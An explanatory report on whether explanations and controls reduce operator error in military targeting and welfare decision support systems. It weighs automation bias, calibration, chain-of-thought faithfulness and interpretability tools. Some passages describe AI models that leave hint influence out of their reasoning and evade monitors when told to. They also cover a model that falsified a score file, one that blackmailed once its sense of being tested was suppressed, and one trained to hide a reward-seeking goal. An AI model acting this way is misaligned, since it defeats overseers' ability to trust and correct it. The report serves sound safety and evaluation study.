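# Whether interpretability and steerability reduce operator error in high-stakes AI decision support

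## How AI enters military and government decisions, and what counts as operator error

A decision support system is software that informs, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to sift surveillance data, draw up lists of possible targets and compare courses of action. Public agencies use them in policing, immigration and welfare, where a score can determine which file a caseworker opens first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that US Central Command reportedly relied on the US military's Maven Smart System to speed up targeting in the war against Iran.

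The operator is the person who acts on the system's output, such as an analyst, commander, caseworker or judge. Operators remain responsible for their decisions, and much of the case for involving them is the hope that they will notice when the software is wrong. Interpretability and steerability might make that more likely. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can learn correctly why a system produced an output and when it is likely to fail. Steerability is the degree to which an authorised person can change the system's behaviour as intended, without unwanted changes elsewhere. To assess the evidence on whether these properties reduce mistaken or harmful decisions, we need to define a mistaken decision and understand how one happens.

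### From source data to action

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun condense it into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to strike them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Decision support can be used in any phase, though its use for setting goals is so far mostly an aspiration. The software may describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend actions such as striking a particular building. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets.

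In a hypothetical target nomination, a drone photographs a building, a phone-location feed places a wanted man's handset nearby, and an old report lists the address as a weapons store. This material may already contain mistakes. The handset may have a new owner, the report may be two years out of date, or the enemy may have planted the evidence. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious problem, which is that when one platform floods the data stream from a single area, both people and computers give that source too much weight. A staff officer who checks dates and origins can catch such mistakes before the model runs.

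The model turns the material into an output, such as "probable weapons store, 0.87". Even when the data is sound, the output can be wrong if the model was trained on data from a different setting. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia. Tests in the new setting can expose the weakness. Without them, it may stay hidden for a long time. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the faults of such systems are sometimes noticeable only after significant harm.

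The display can mislead users even when the model is right. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that shows a 90% chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The figure is the same, but the second wording allows that the present case may be different. A large language model that writes the accompanying reasons may also fabricate them, and fabricated reasons tend to fit what the user expects. Designers can prevent some of these problems by displaying the date of the photograph and the weak points of the evidence.

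The analyst first gets involved at this point. She can compare the nomination with other sources, ask for another drone pass, reject it or send it up to the commander. Nobody has been harmed yet. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from decision support indirect because a false identification does damage only if a person accepts it and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon may strike on it immediately. The damage assessment after an attack offers one more chance to find the mistake before the next nomination, though too late for the people in the building.

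A welfare office makes decisions through a similar chain, but the consequences are slower. Suppose an agency matches benefit claims against payroll data, and an employer files a claimant's March wages late, so two months' pay appears in April. The model gives the claim a high risk score, and the caseworker sees the label "probable undeclared income". Because the model learned from past fraud inquiries, its scores also reflect inspectors' habits in choosing whom to investigate. The caseworker could ask for the payslips and see the mistake in a minute. If she suspends the payment instead, the claimant can appeal, but this leaves the last check to the person with the least time and money to carry it out.

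If the caseworker suspends that payment, she commits an operator error, meaning a mistaken final decision, whether or not the advice was also mistaken. If she looks at the payslips and clears the claim, only the system has erred. Clearing a claim that the system correctly flagged would also be an operator error. The operator is not necessarily to blame for an operator error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces bad reliance on automation to the user, the technical design and the organisation, and a caseworker with four minutes per file may have had little choice.

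The same file illustrates both remedies, interpretability and steering. "Probable undeclared income" is an explanation, which here means any information a system shows with an output to account for it, such as reasons, evidence, a confidence figure or written reasoning. The line contributes to interpretability only if it correctly accounts for the score, and it would contribute more if it helped her learn that late payrolls cause false flags. When she clears the claim, she overrides the system, which means she rejects one output but leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, so the next late payroll will produce another false flag. To steer the system, someone with the authority to do so would change how it counts late wages, then check that scores on unrelated claims had not changed.

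Blanchard and Bruun argue that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can "challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Operators often miss mistakes they could catch. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking. It leads to what Kahn and colleagues (2024) call errors of omission and errors of commission. An analyst commits an error of omission by missing a rocket launcher that the software did not flag, and an error of commission by approving a strike on a bakery that the software labelled a weapons store. In the welfare office, errors of omission are harder to notice because nobody opens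 the files that the system does not flag.

Automation bias can occur even with simple software. Kahn and colleagues (2024) cite the UK Post Office, which relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, even though a software fault was more plausible than hundreds of them turning to theft and fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of the same bias when people use AI advice, including in medical diagnosis, and its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

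People can also err through algorithm aversion, which means distrusting automated advice even when it is the better guide. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Both tendencies are states of mind, but an experimenter can observe only behavior. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish relying on a system from one's attitude toward it, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Every decision made on advice falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the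 advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance: operator error |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: operator error | Correct decision, if the task is yes-or-no |

Kahn and colleagues (2026) sort West Point cadets' answers into these same cells. Errors of omission fit them only if the system's silence counts as advice that there is nothing to detect, and many experiments cannot record such errors.

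### Counting the errors

For a yes-or-no task the table turns into a short formula:

final error = (1 − a)·f + a·u

Here *a* is the system's accuracy, *f* the rate at which the operator follows wrong advice, and *u* the rate at which the operator rejects right advice. The term (1 − a)·f counts the system's mistakes that the operator accepts, and a·u counts the mistakes the operator adds.

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and the operator follows 60% of its wrong advice and rejects 5% of its right advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and the operator follows 60 of them. The other 900 are right, and the operator rejects 45 of them. That makes 105 errors, or 10.5%, compared with 100 for the system alone. The operator caught 40 mistakes but introduced 45, so the human check made the decisions slightly less accurate. The 60% figure is in line with an experiment in *When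 Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which participants who saw no explanations correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases.

An explanation that makes the operator more critical might lower *f* to 0.40. If the operator also becomes more critical of right advice and *u* rises to 0.08, the errors number 40 + 72, or 11.2%. The total has risen even though the explanation prevented a third of the overreliance. If *u* stays at 0.05, the errors number 40 + 45, or 8.5%, which is below the 10% error rate of the AI alone. Because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice at 90% accuracy, an extra percentage point of *u* adds nine times as many errors as an extra point of *f*. A 20-point fall in *f* therefore offsets a rise in *u* of only 2.2 points.

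An operator's value therefore depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If *f* stays at 0.60 and *u* at 0.05, the operator and system together are wrong in about 5.6% of cases when the system is 99% accurate, compared with 1% for the system alone. When the system is 70% accurate, they are wrong in 21.5% of cases, compared with 30% for the system alone. This is awkward when a model moves to a new theatre and its accuracy drops without anyone noticing, because the same operator habits can go from adding errors to reducing them.

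Unlike explanations, which work on *f* and *u*, steering can work on *a* directly. If correcting the late-payroll fault raises accuracy from 90% to 93% and the operator behaves as before, final error falls from 10.5% to about 8.9%, nearly as good as with the helpful explanation. But the operator's behavior may change. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues (2026), found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system of constant high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varies. If *f* rises to 0.80 in response to the better system, final error is about 10.3%, and nearly all of the gain is lost.

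The formula assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice arrives at the right answer. That is true by definition when there are only two possible answers. It fails when the operator has to choose among several targets or levels of benefit, because he or she can reject one wrong answer and pick another. If that happens with a quarter of the 40 mistakes caught in the original example, the error rate rises from 10.5% to 11.5%. The formula also leaves out the time that a rejection takes.

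Published experiments do not always report these rates. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures overreliance and underreliance only where the user's initial answer differed from the system's, which isolates the influence of the advice but produces much larger numbers. If the operator had already reached the same answer in 800 of the 900 cases above where the recommendation was right, and all 45 rejections came from the other 100, underreliance would be 45% on that measure and 5% in the formula.

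### Weighting the errors by harm

So far the calculation counts a missed target and a dead family equally. Weighting each error by the harm it does gives a total of (1 − a)·f times the harm of following wrong advice, plus a·u times the harm of rejecting right advice. The table does this for the examples above, per 1,000 recommendations, with arbitrary weights of ten units of harm for one kind of error and one unit for the other.

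| | Errors | Harm if following wrong advice is ten times worse | Harm if rejecting right advice is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Operator, no explanation | 105 | 645 | 510 |
| Explanation, *f* = 0.40, *u* = 0.08 | 112 | 472 | 760 |
| Explanation, *f* = 0.40, *u* = 0.05 | 85 | 445 | 490 |

The column that treats following wrong advice as ten times worse than rejecting right advice suits a system that nominates targets. Following a wrong nomination kills people who should have been safe, while rejecting a right one lets a legitimate target go for the day. With this weighting, the explanation that raised the error count looks like a clear improvement, and any ratio above 1.35 to one is enough to make it an improvement.

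The result reverses when rejecting right advice is the worse error, as with a system that identifies aircraft as civilian, where the Vincennes is the worst case. The explanation that spreads doubt evenly then raises the harm by half, and the best policy on these numbers is to leave the system's advice as it is. A system that flags some cases and clears others needs separate values of *f* and *u* for each kind of advice, because an average would hide which errors the explanation had reduced. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a scoring rule to build payoffs into the measurement of reliance, but choosing those payoffs is still a political and legal judgment that a statistician cannot make for a ministry.

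An explanation or a control therefore has to lower total harm across all the advice that operators receive, right and wrong. Many of the measures that researchers and vendors find easiest to collect don't show whether it does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the system did agree with its advice more often (a correlation of .425), but agreement is compatible with almost any error rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. In the worked example, agreement falls from 91.5% to 86.8% with the explanation that adds errors and to 89.5% with the one that removes them, so a fall in agreement could mean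 more errors or fewer.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the system's prediction and then an explanation of it. The prediction improved their accuracy, and the explanation raised their confidence without improving accuracy further.

Few experiments allow the full calculation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Thirteen reported overreliance as a separate measure, but only eight reported underreliance, which affected the result of the unweighted example most. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis also found that research has paid little attention to whether users can contest or change the assistance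 they get, so there is less evidence on steerability than on explanations.

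## What interpretability offers an operator, and how to check an explanation

An explanation can make an operator more selective about which advice to accept only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. If good and bad nominations come with the same fluent paragraph, the analyst can only trust all of them more or all of them less.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is whether it seems coherent to a person, utility is whether it helps the person do the job, and faithfulness is whether it matches what actually produced the output. An operator can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, because a false account of a computation can read as well as a true one.

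Decision support systems can offer highlighted inputs, the sources and dates of the evidence, a confidence figure, written reasoning, or an analysis of the model's internal state. Each exposes different mistakes and needs a different test.

### Feature attribution and saliency maps

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. In a text, each word or word fragment gets a score. The scores for a photograph form a coloured overlay called a saliency map. Beside the nomination "probable weapons store, 0.87", the analyst might see a short list: phone location 0.46, truck at the loading bay 0.28, old report 0.09.

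*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts the ways of calculating such numbers into families. Perturbation methods delete or mask one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. These methods measure slightly different things, so they can rank the same features differently.

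Attribution is good at showing when a model relied on something irrelevant. If the overlay on the drone photograph highlights the date stamp in the corner rather than the building, the analyst can reject the nomination without any training in statistics. A caseworker who sees that a fraud score rests almost entirely on April's income has a reason to ask what happened in March. But neither of them can tell from the attribution whether a highlighted item is true, or whether the input was missing something important.

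A plain list of inputs also doesn't show which ones the model used in combination. In an example from the same thesis, a model checks a claim about a man called Rodney, and the highlighted words are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The highlights do not show that the model matched the name in the claim with the name in the evidence. Some newer methods address this by scoring pairs of words or phrases. For the nomination, the analyst would want to know whether the phone and the truck counted separately or only because they arrived together.

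One check for faithfulness is to replace the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with random ones and produce the saliency map again. The randomised model can no longer recognise a weapons store, so if the map barely changes, it was only showing edges and contrast in the photograph. This test, from the saliency research of the 2010s, is an easy first screen, but passing it proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

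A more informative check is to remove the cited feature and run the model again. Suppose the score falls from 0.87 to 0.41 without the phone location, but only to 0.85 without a feature ranked near the bottom of the list. That is decent evidence that the list is faithful. The test can mislead, though. If two feeds report the same handset, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model depends heavily on the pair. Covering the loading bay in a photograph with a grey box also creates an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change simply because the image is unusual. If a perturbation method produced the list, removing the same features one by one mostly repeats the calculation.

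### Sources and dates of the evidence

The second kind of explanation describes the evidence, not the model. It shows the record of which sensor or agency supplied each item, when, and from where. The analyst sees that the photograph is from this morning, the phone location is three hours old, and the weapons-store report is 26 months old and comes from a single informant.

This can expose mistakes that studying the model would not, such as an outdated entry in a target list or three reports that all repeat one original. It also suggests next steps the analyst can take without knowing machine learning, such as opening the original report or looking for a newer one.

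Checking the dates of a model's sources won't show whether the model misread a good photograph. The dates can also make old information look current. A database may show when someone last edited a record, while the analyst needs to know when someone last looked at the building. If a clerk copied a ten-year-old address into a new system yesterday, the address may carry yesterday's date.

A language model may answer mostly from its training and cite documents that fit the answer but weren't used to produce it. A tester can also use the removal test here, by taking the cited report out of the input and asking again. If the answer stays the same, either the remaining evidence was sufficient or the model didn't use the report. Removing the other documents one at a time helps to tell which.

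### Stated confidence

A confidence figure may come from the scores a model calculates for its possible outputs, or a language model may write "90% certain" in its text. The two can differ for the same answer, so testers have to check the one the operator will see. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* rated predicted probabilities 4.42 out of 5 for clarity on visual puzzles, compared with about 3.5 for heatmaps and for written explanations.

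A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right: of all outputs marked 0.87, about 87% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the outputs into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

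Here *n_b* is the number of outputs in band *b*, and *N* is the total. The following example has 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are right.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 564 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 0.87 | 300 | 261 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. Even an error this small can leave mistakes unchecked. Suppose a busy analyst double-checks only nominations below 0.90. She never examines the 600 in the top band, which contain 36 of the 100 mistakes. If the 0.98 confidence had been accurate, that band would have contained 12. The bottom band has the widest gap in the table, but it does less damage because it only makes her check some nominations that were more likely to be correct than their scores indicated.

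A low calibration error doesn't make the figure useful either. A system that marked every one of these nominations 0.90 would have a calibration error of zero, but it wouldn't help the analyst choose which to check. An average can also hide poor calibration within a group. Suppose half of the nominations marked 0.87 come from the countryside, where 147 of 150 are right, and half from cities, where 114 of 150 are right. The band as a whole still looks perfectly calibrated, but the proportion right in cities is only 0.76.

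Calibration tests need cases where someone later established the truth, and those are scarce in war. Among 50 verified nominations, a system that is right 98% of the time makes one mistake on average, and one that is right 94% of the time makes three. Chance alone can easily produce that difference. In a welfare office, the verified cases are mostly those that an inspector chose to investigate, so a confidence figure calibrated on them may not hold for everyone else. And if an enemy plants evidence that misleads the model, the model will assign high confidence to a wrong nomination.

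### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out its steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The text looks like careful analysis, and an operator who reads it can catch a misread date, a confusion between two streets with the same name, or an assumption she knows to be false. She can check each factual claim against its source in minutes, but she can check only what the model wrote down.

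To find out what a model's written reasoning omits, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Similarly, if a prompt mentions that the colonel believes a building is a weapons store, a military analyst would want to know whether that sentence produced the model's assessment.

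The best-known results come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025, its researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. A companion paper by Young describes the 25% as the figure for only some hint types. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator should not take length as a sign of honesty.

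Those models are now old. Young ran the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The choice of model therefore matters to a buyer who cares about written reasoning, and the buyer would have to test how often each model acknowledges such hints.

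Acknowledgment also varied with the type of hint. When a hint pointed to a model's own earlier answer and changed the result, the model's reasoning acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time. This is a concern for intelligence work, where an assessment often starts from last week's. All of these percentages are rough because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

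Many systems show the operator only the final answer and a short justification, and keep the reasoning in a separate channel. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two channels in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
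| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An operator who saw only the answer would have seen any sign of the hint in about a third of these cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that disclosed hints most often in the other study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer 92.5% of the time. However, that study searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are common in ordinary reasoning that runs to thousands of words. A short answer is less likely to contain them, so the true gap between reasoning and answer is probably smaller. Even so, whoever audits such a system needs the full reasoning.

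Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They first reproduced the earlier result on three small models, where at least 80% of the relevant cases failed the hint test. Then they applied other tests to the failures. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had influenced it. In many settings more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed, and in one setting 60% did. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that mattered to the answer.

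They also sampled the reasoning many times for each question. If *c* of *n* samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* samples does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For instance, if 10 of 100 samples mention the hint, a reader of one sample has a 10% chance of seeing it, and a reader of 16 samples has an 84% chance. With the professor hint, one model reached about 90% at 16 samples, although the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, more samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference as a sign that the first kind of omission is mostly compression and the second is something worse.

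This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning is a sham, but it is less reassuring for an operator, who normally reads only one sample. Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can still transmit part of the hint's effect to the answer. In the colonel's case, that would mean the model wrote a real argument and used it, but an opinion that appears nowhere in the argument tilted it. A tester can use the same method, sampling the same assessment 16 times to look for influences that a single text omits.

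The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well a monitor, usually a second AI model, can infer what the first model did or what influenced it. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because a monitor can make these inferences even when the reasoning is not a complete account.

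OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline under ordinary conditions, in which nobody asked the model to hide anything, to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared texts of equal length, but in two sets of tests it persisted even in long texts. One of these used health questions with a patient's opinion as the cue. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra's final answers to these questions cited the cue more often than Sol's did, so the cue's influence was easier to detect from the answers than before, though harder to detect from the reasoning.

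Astra could also evade some monitors when OpenAI's testers told it to, though OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their chain of thought.

A model's architecture may further reduce how much of its reasoning it writes down. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so it can compute more between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard.

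### Analysis of the model's internals

If the text omits something, researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes an input. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen concept, such as "this document is fake". A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for, and it may pick up information that the model contains but doesn't use. Other tools decompose the activations into thousands of features or translate them into sentences. The translations are more detailed, but they take more compute and can also be fabricated.

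Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool at Anthropic called the Jacobian lens. It produces a list of words that the model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them. Let *h_ℓ* be the activation at layer ℓ. A small change in *h_ℓ* ripples through the later layers and alters the final one, and a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes by how much. On one prompt, that matrix mixes the general meaning of the activation with the use the model happens to make of it there. The researchers therefore averaged it over a thousand prompts and over positions in the text:

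J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The matrix *J_ℓ* converts the activation into the form used by the final layer. The model's own matrix *W_U* then turns the result into scores for words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Once *J_ℓ* is known, reading a layer takes one extra matrix multiplication.

A word on the list might be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap usually provides, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and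 the answer changed accordingly.

When Claude read search results that someone had planted to manipulate it, the lens showed "injection" and "fake". During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. An intelligence summary could contain both planted evidence and invented figures, with nothing in the text to reveal them.

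The lens also raised a doubt about testing in general. In a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to those words, the model sometimes blackmailed the executive. A defence ministry that tries out a system in an exercise would want to know whether the model recognises it as an exercise, since good results may depend partly on that.

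To see whether such tools find faults that nobody has pointed out, researchers plant a known flaw in a model. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that others at Anthropic had trained to seek high scores from the biased scoring systems used in its training and to conceal that aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's output even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a normal version of the model. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word. However, the researchers knew which two words to count. An investigator who didn't would have had to notice them among "chat", "assistant" and other routine entries.

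Auditing games test that harder task by giving a tool to an investigator who does not know what the flaw is. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and uses AI agents as investigators, because human investigators are scarce and cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. The tools often found relevant evidence that the agents failed to use. Success also depended on how the flaw was trained into the model, and results from the easier kinds of training often did not carry over to the harder ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether tools that find planted flaws will also find those that arise naturally in training. A good score is a reason to try a tool, but it is far from a guarantee that the tool will find whatever is wrong with a targeting model.

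The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A reader who sees "hospital", "weapons" and "north" cannot tell which words belong together. Some readouts make no sense. By Anthropic's estimate, the patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model can recall simple facts and classify text without them. A nomination produced by routine pattern-matching might therefore not show up in the lens. Anthropic developed the tool and tested it on its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

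### What an operator can use in minutes, and who can look inside

Most of these tests are for developers and testers, who need days or weeks to run them. The operator benefits only if they finish the tests before she starts using the system.

| Explanation | What an operator can do in minutes | What a tester can do in weeks | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Notice reliance on something irrelevant | Randomise the weights; remove features and rerun | Weights for the first test, inputs and outputs for the second |
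| Sources and dates | Open the original and look for a newer one | Remove cited documents and rerun; trace how dates enter the database | The source databases |
| Stated confidence | Decide what to check first | Measure calibration by place and type of case | Outputs with verified outcomes |
| Written reasoning | Check its factual claims | Plant hints; sample the reasoning repeatedly | The full reasoning as well as the answer |
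| Internal analysis | Respond to an alert, if a tester has validated it | Build probes or lenses and try them on planted flaws | Weights and activations |

An analyst with ten minutes for a nomination will not read word lists from dozens of layers. At most, she could expect a warning, perhaps one that appears when the lens shows "fake" while the model reads a document. Someone would first have to measure how often the warning appears for genuine documents, because every false alarm pushes her towards rejecting correct advice.

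The last column of the table matters most for a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. A customer who can only send and receive text can still measure calibration, remove documents and plant hints. If the developer returns only a summary of the reasoning, the hint test becomes much weaker, for the reasons shown in Young's comparison of the two channels. The customer can't randomise the weights or apply the Jacobian lens.

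Internal analysis requires access to both a model's weights and its prompts, and on a military network different people may have access to each. The developer's engineers understand the weights but may lack the clearance to see classified prompts, while the ministry's testers can see the prompts but may have only the ordinary interface. Even when the model runs on the ministry's own servers, the ministry may have no technical means or legal right to inspect the weights. Access depends on the contract, and armed forces and developers publish little about those terms. A ministry that wants internal analysis would have to negotiate before buying, either to obtain the weights or to have cleared staff from the developer run the tests on site. With an open-weight model, the ministry's own testers can start at once.

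### When a faithful explanation is no help

Suppose the nomination passes every test. The attribution list gives most of the weight to the informant's report, and when a tester removes the report, the score collapses. The 0.87 comes from a well-calibrated system. The written reasoning cites the report, and the lens shows "weapons" and "storage" at the expected point. Each explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, but the nomination is still wrong because the tenants moved out a year ago and the building is now a bakery.

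None of these tests could have caught that mistake, because they only compare the explanation with the model, and the data did not match the world. The date on the report would have given the analyst a reason to doubt it, but only a fresh look at the building would have settled the question. If stale or planted data cause many of a particular system's mistakes, spending money on providing dates and original documents and flying another drone pass may prevent more of them than spending the same money on explaining the model.

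An unfaithful explanation can also be useful for a single decision if it points to something the operator can check. Suppose a language model flags a claim mainly because of the claimant's postcode, but the explanation it generates is that two months' pay arrived in April. The caseworker still checks the payslips because of that explanation, finds that payroll was late, and clears the claim.

She now believes that the system has trouble with late payrolls and doesn't suspect the postcode, so in later cases she will be on her guard at the wrong times. Anyone who wants to change the system, and not just overrule it, needs to know the true cause. If she reports late payrolls as the fault, the agency will correct how the system counts wages, and people in that postcode will go on getting high scores.

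## What steerability means, who holds it, and how to test it

A caseworker who traces a run of false flags to a postcode usually can't fix the fault herself. She can clear the claim in front of her, but other people decide how the model weighs a postcode, which claims it scores, and how high a score must be before a claim is sent to her.

The US government adopted an official definition of steerability in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. It separately defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Neither definition mentions side effects. An adjustment that removed the postcode's influence and also stopped the system from noticing undeclared second jobs could count as steering under this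 wording, even though a welfare office would not want the second effect.

### Where people can change a system's behaviour

The developer has the deepest influence on a model because training shapes what it knows, which requests it refuses, and how it responds to instructions. Training is also the slowest way to change a model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling about the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude models, nobody can update a Claude model like conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the military and its cloud providers test the replacement before they approve it.

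The agency that deploys the model writes standing instructions, such as "mark any claim that rests on one source as unconfirmed", which the model receives before every task. The agency also sets permissions, which determine what databases and tools the software can use. Permissions limit the software even if the model fails to follow an instruction. For example, software without access to the drone-tasking system can't task a drone, unless the agency has left a gap in the permissions.

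Agencies write and test their instructions with a particular model, and those instructions may not work as well with a different one. Gupta (2026) reports in the opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that the Maven targeting system included prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and that Pentagon users expected recertification without Claude to take 12 to 18 months. Yet the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. If it replaces a model every few months but tests its instructions only once a year, for much of the year it won't know how the current model responds to them.

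A commander or manager usually adjusts numbers and leaves the model alone. In the calibration example of 1,000 nominations, if a commander sets the threshold at 0.90, analysts see 600 nominations, of which 36 are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 adds 300 nominations, of which 39 are wrong. Analysts then have 50% more nominations to review, and the share that are wrong rises from 6% to 8.3%, but they also see 261 more real targets. A threshold is the most predictable control because anyone can calculate its effect on past cases. However, it can't separate cases with the same score, such as late payrolls and hidden income that both score 0.87.

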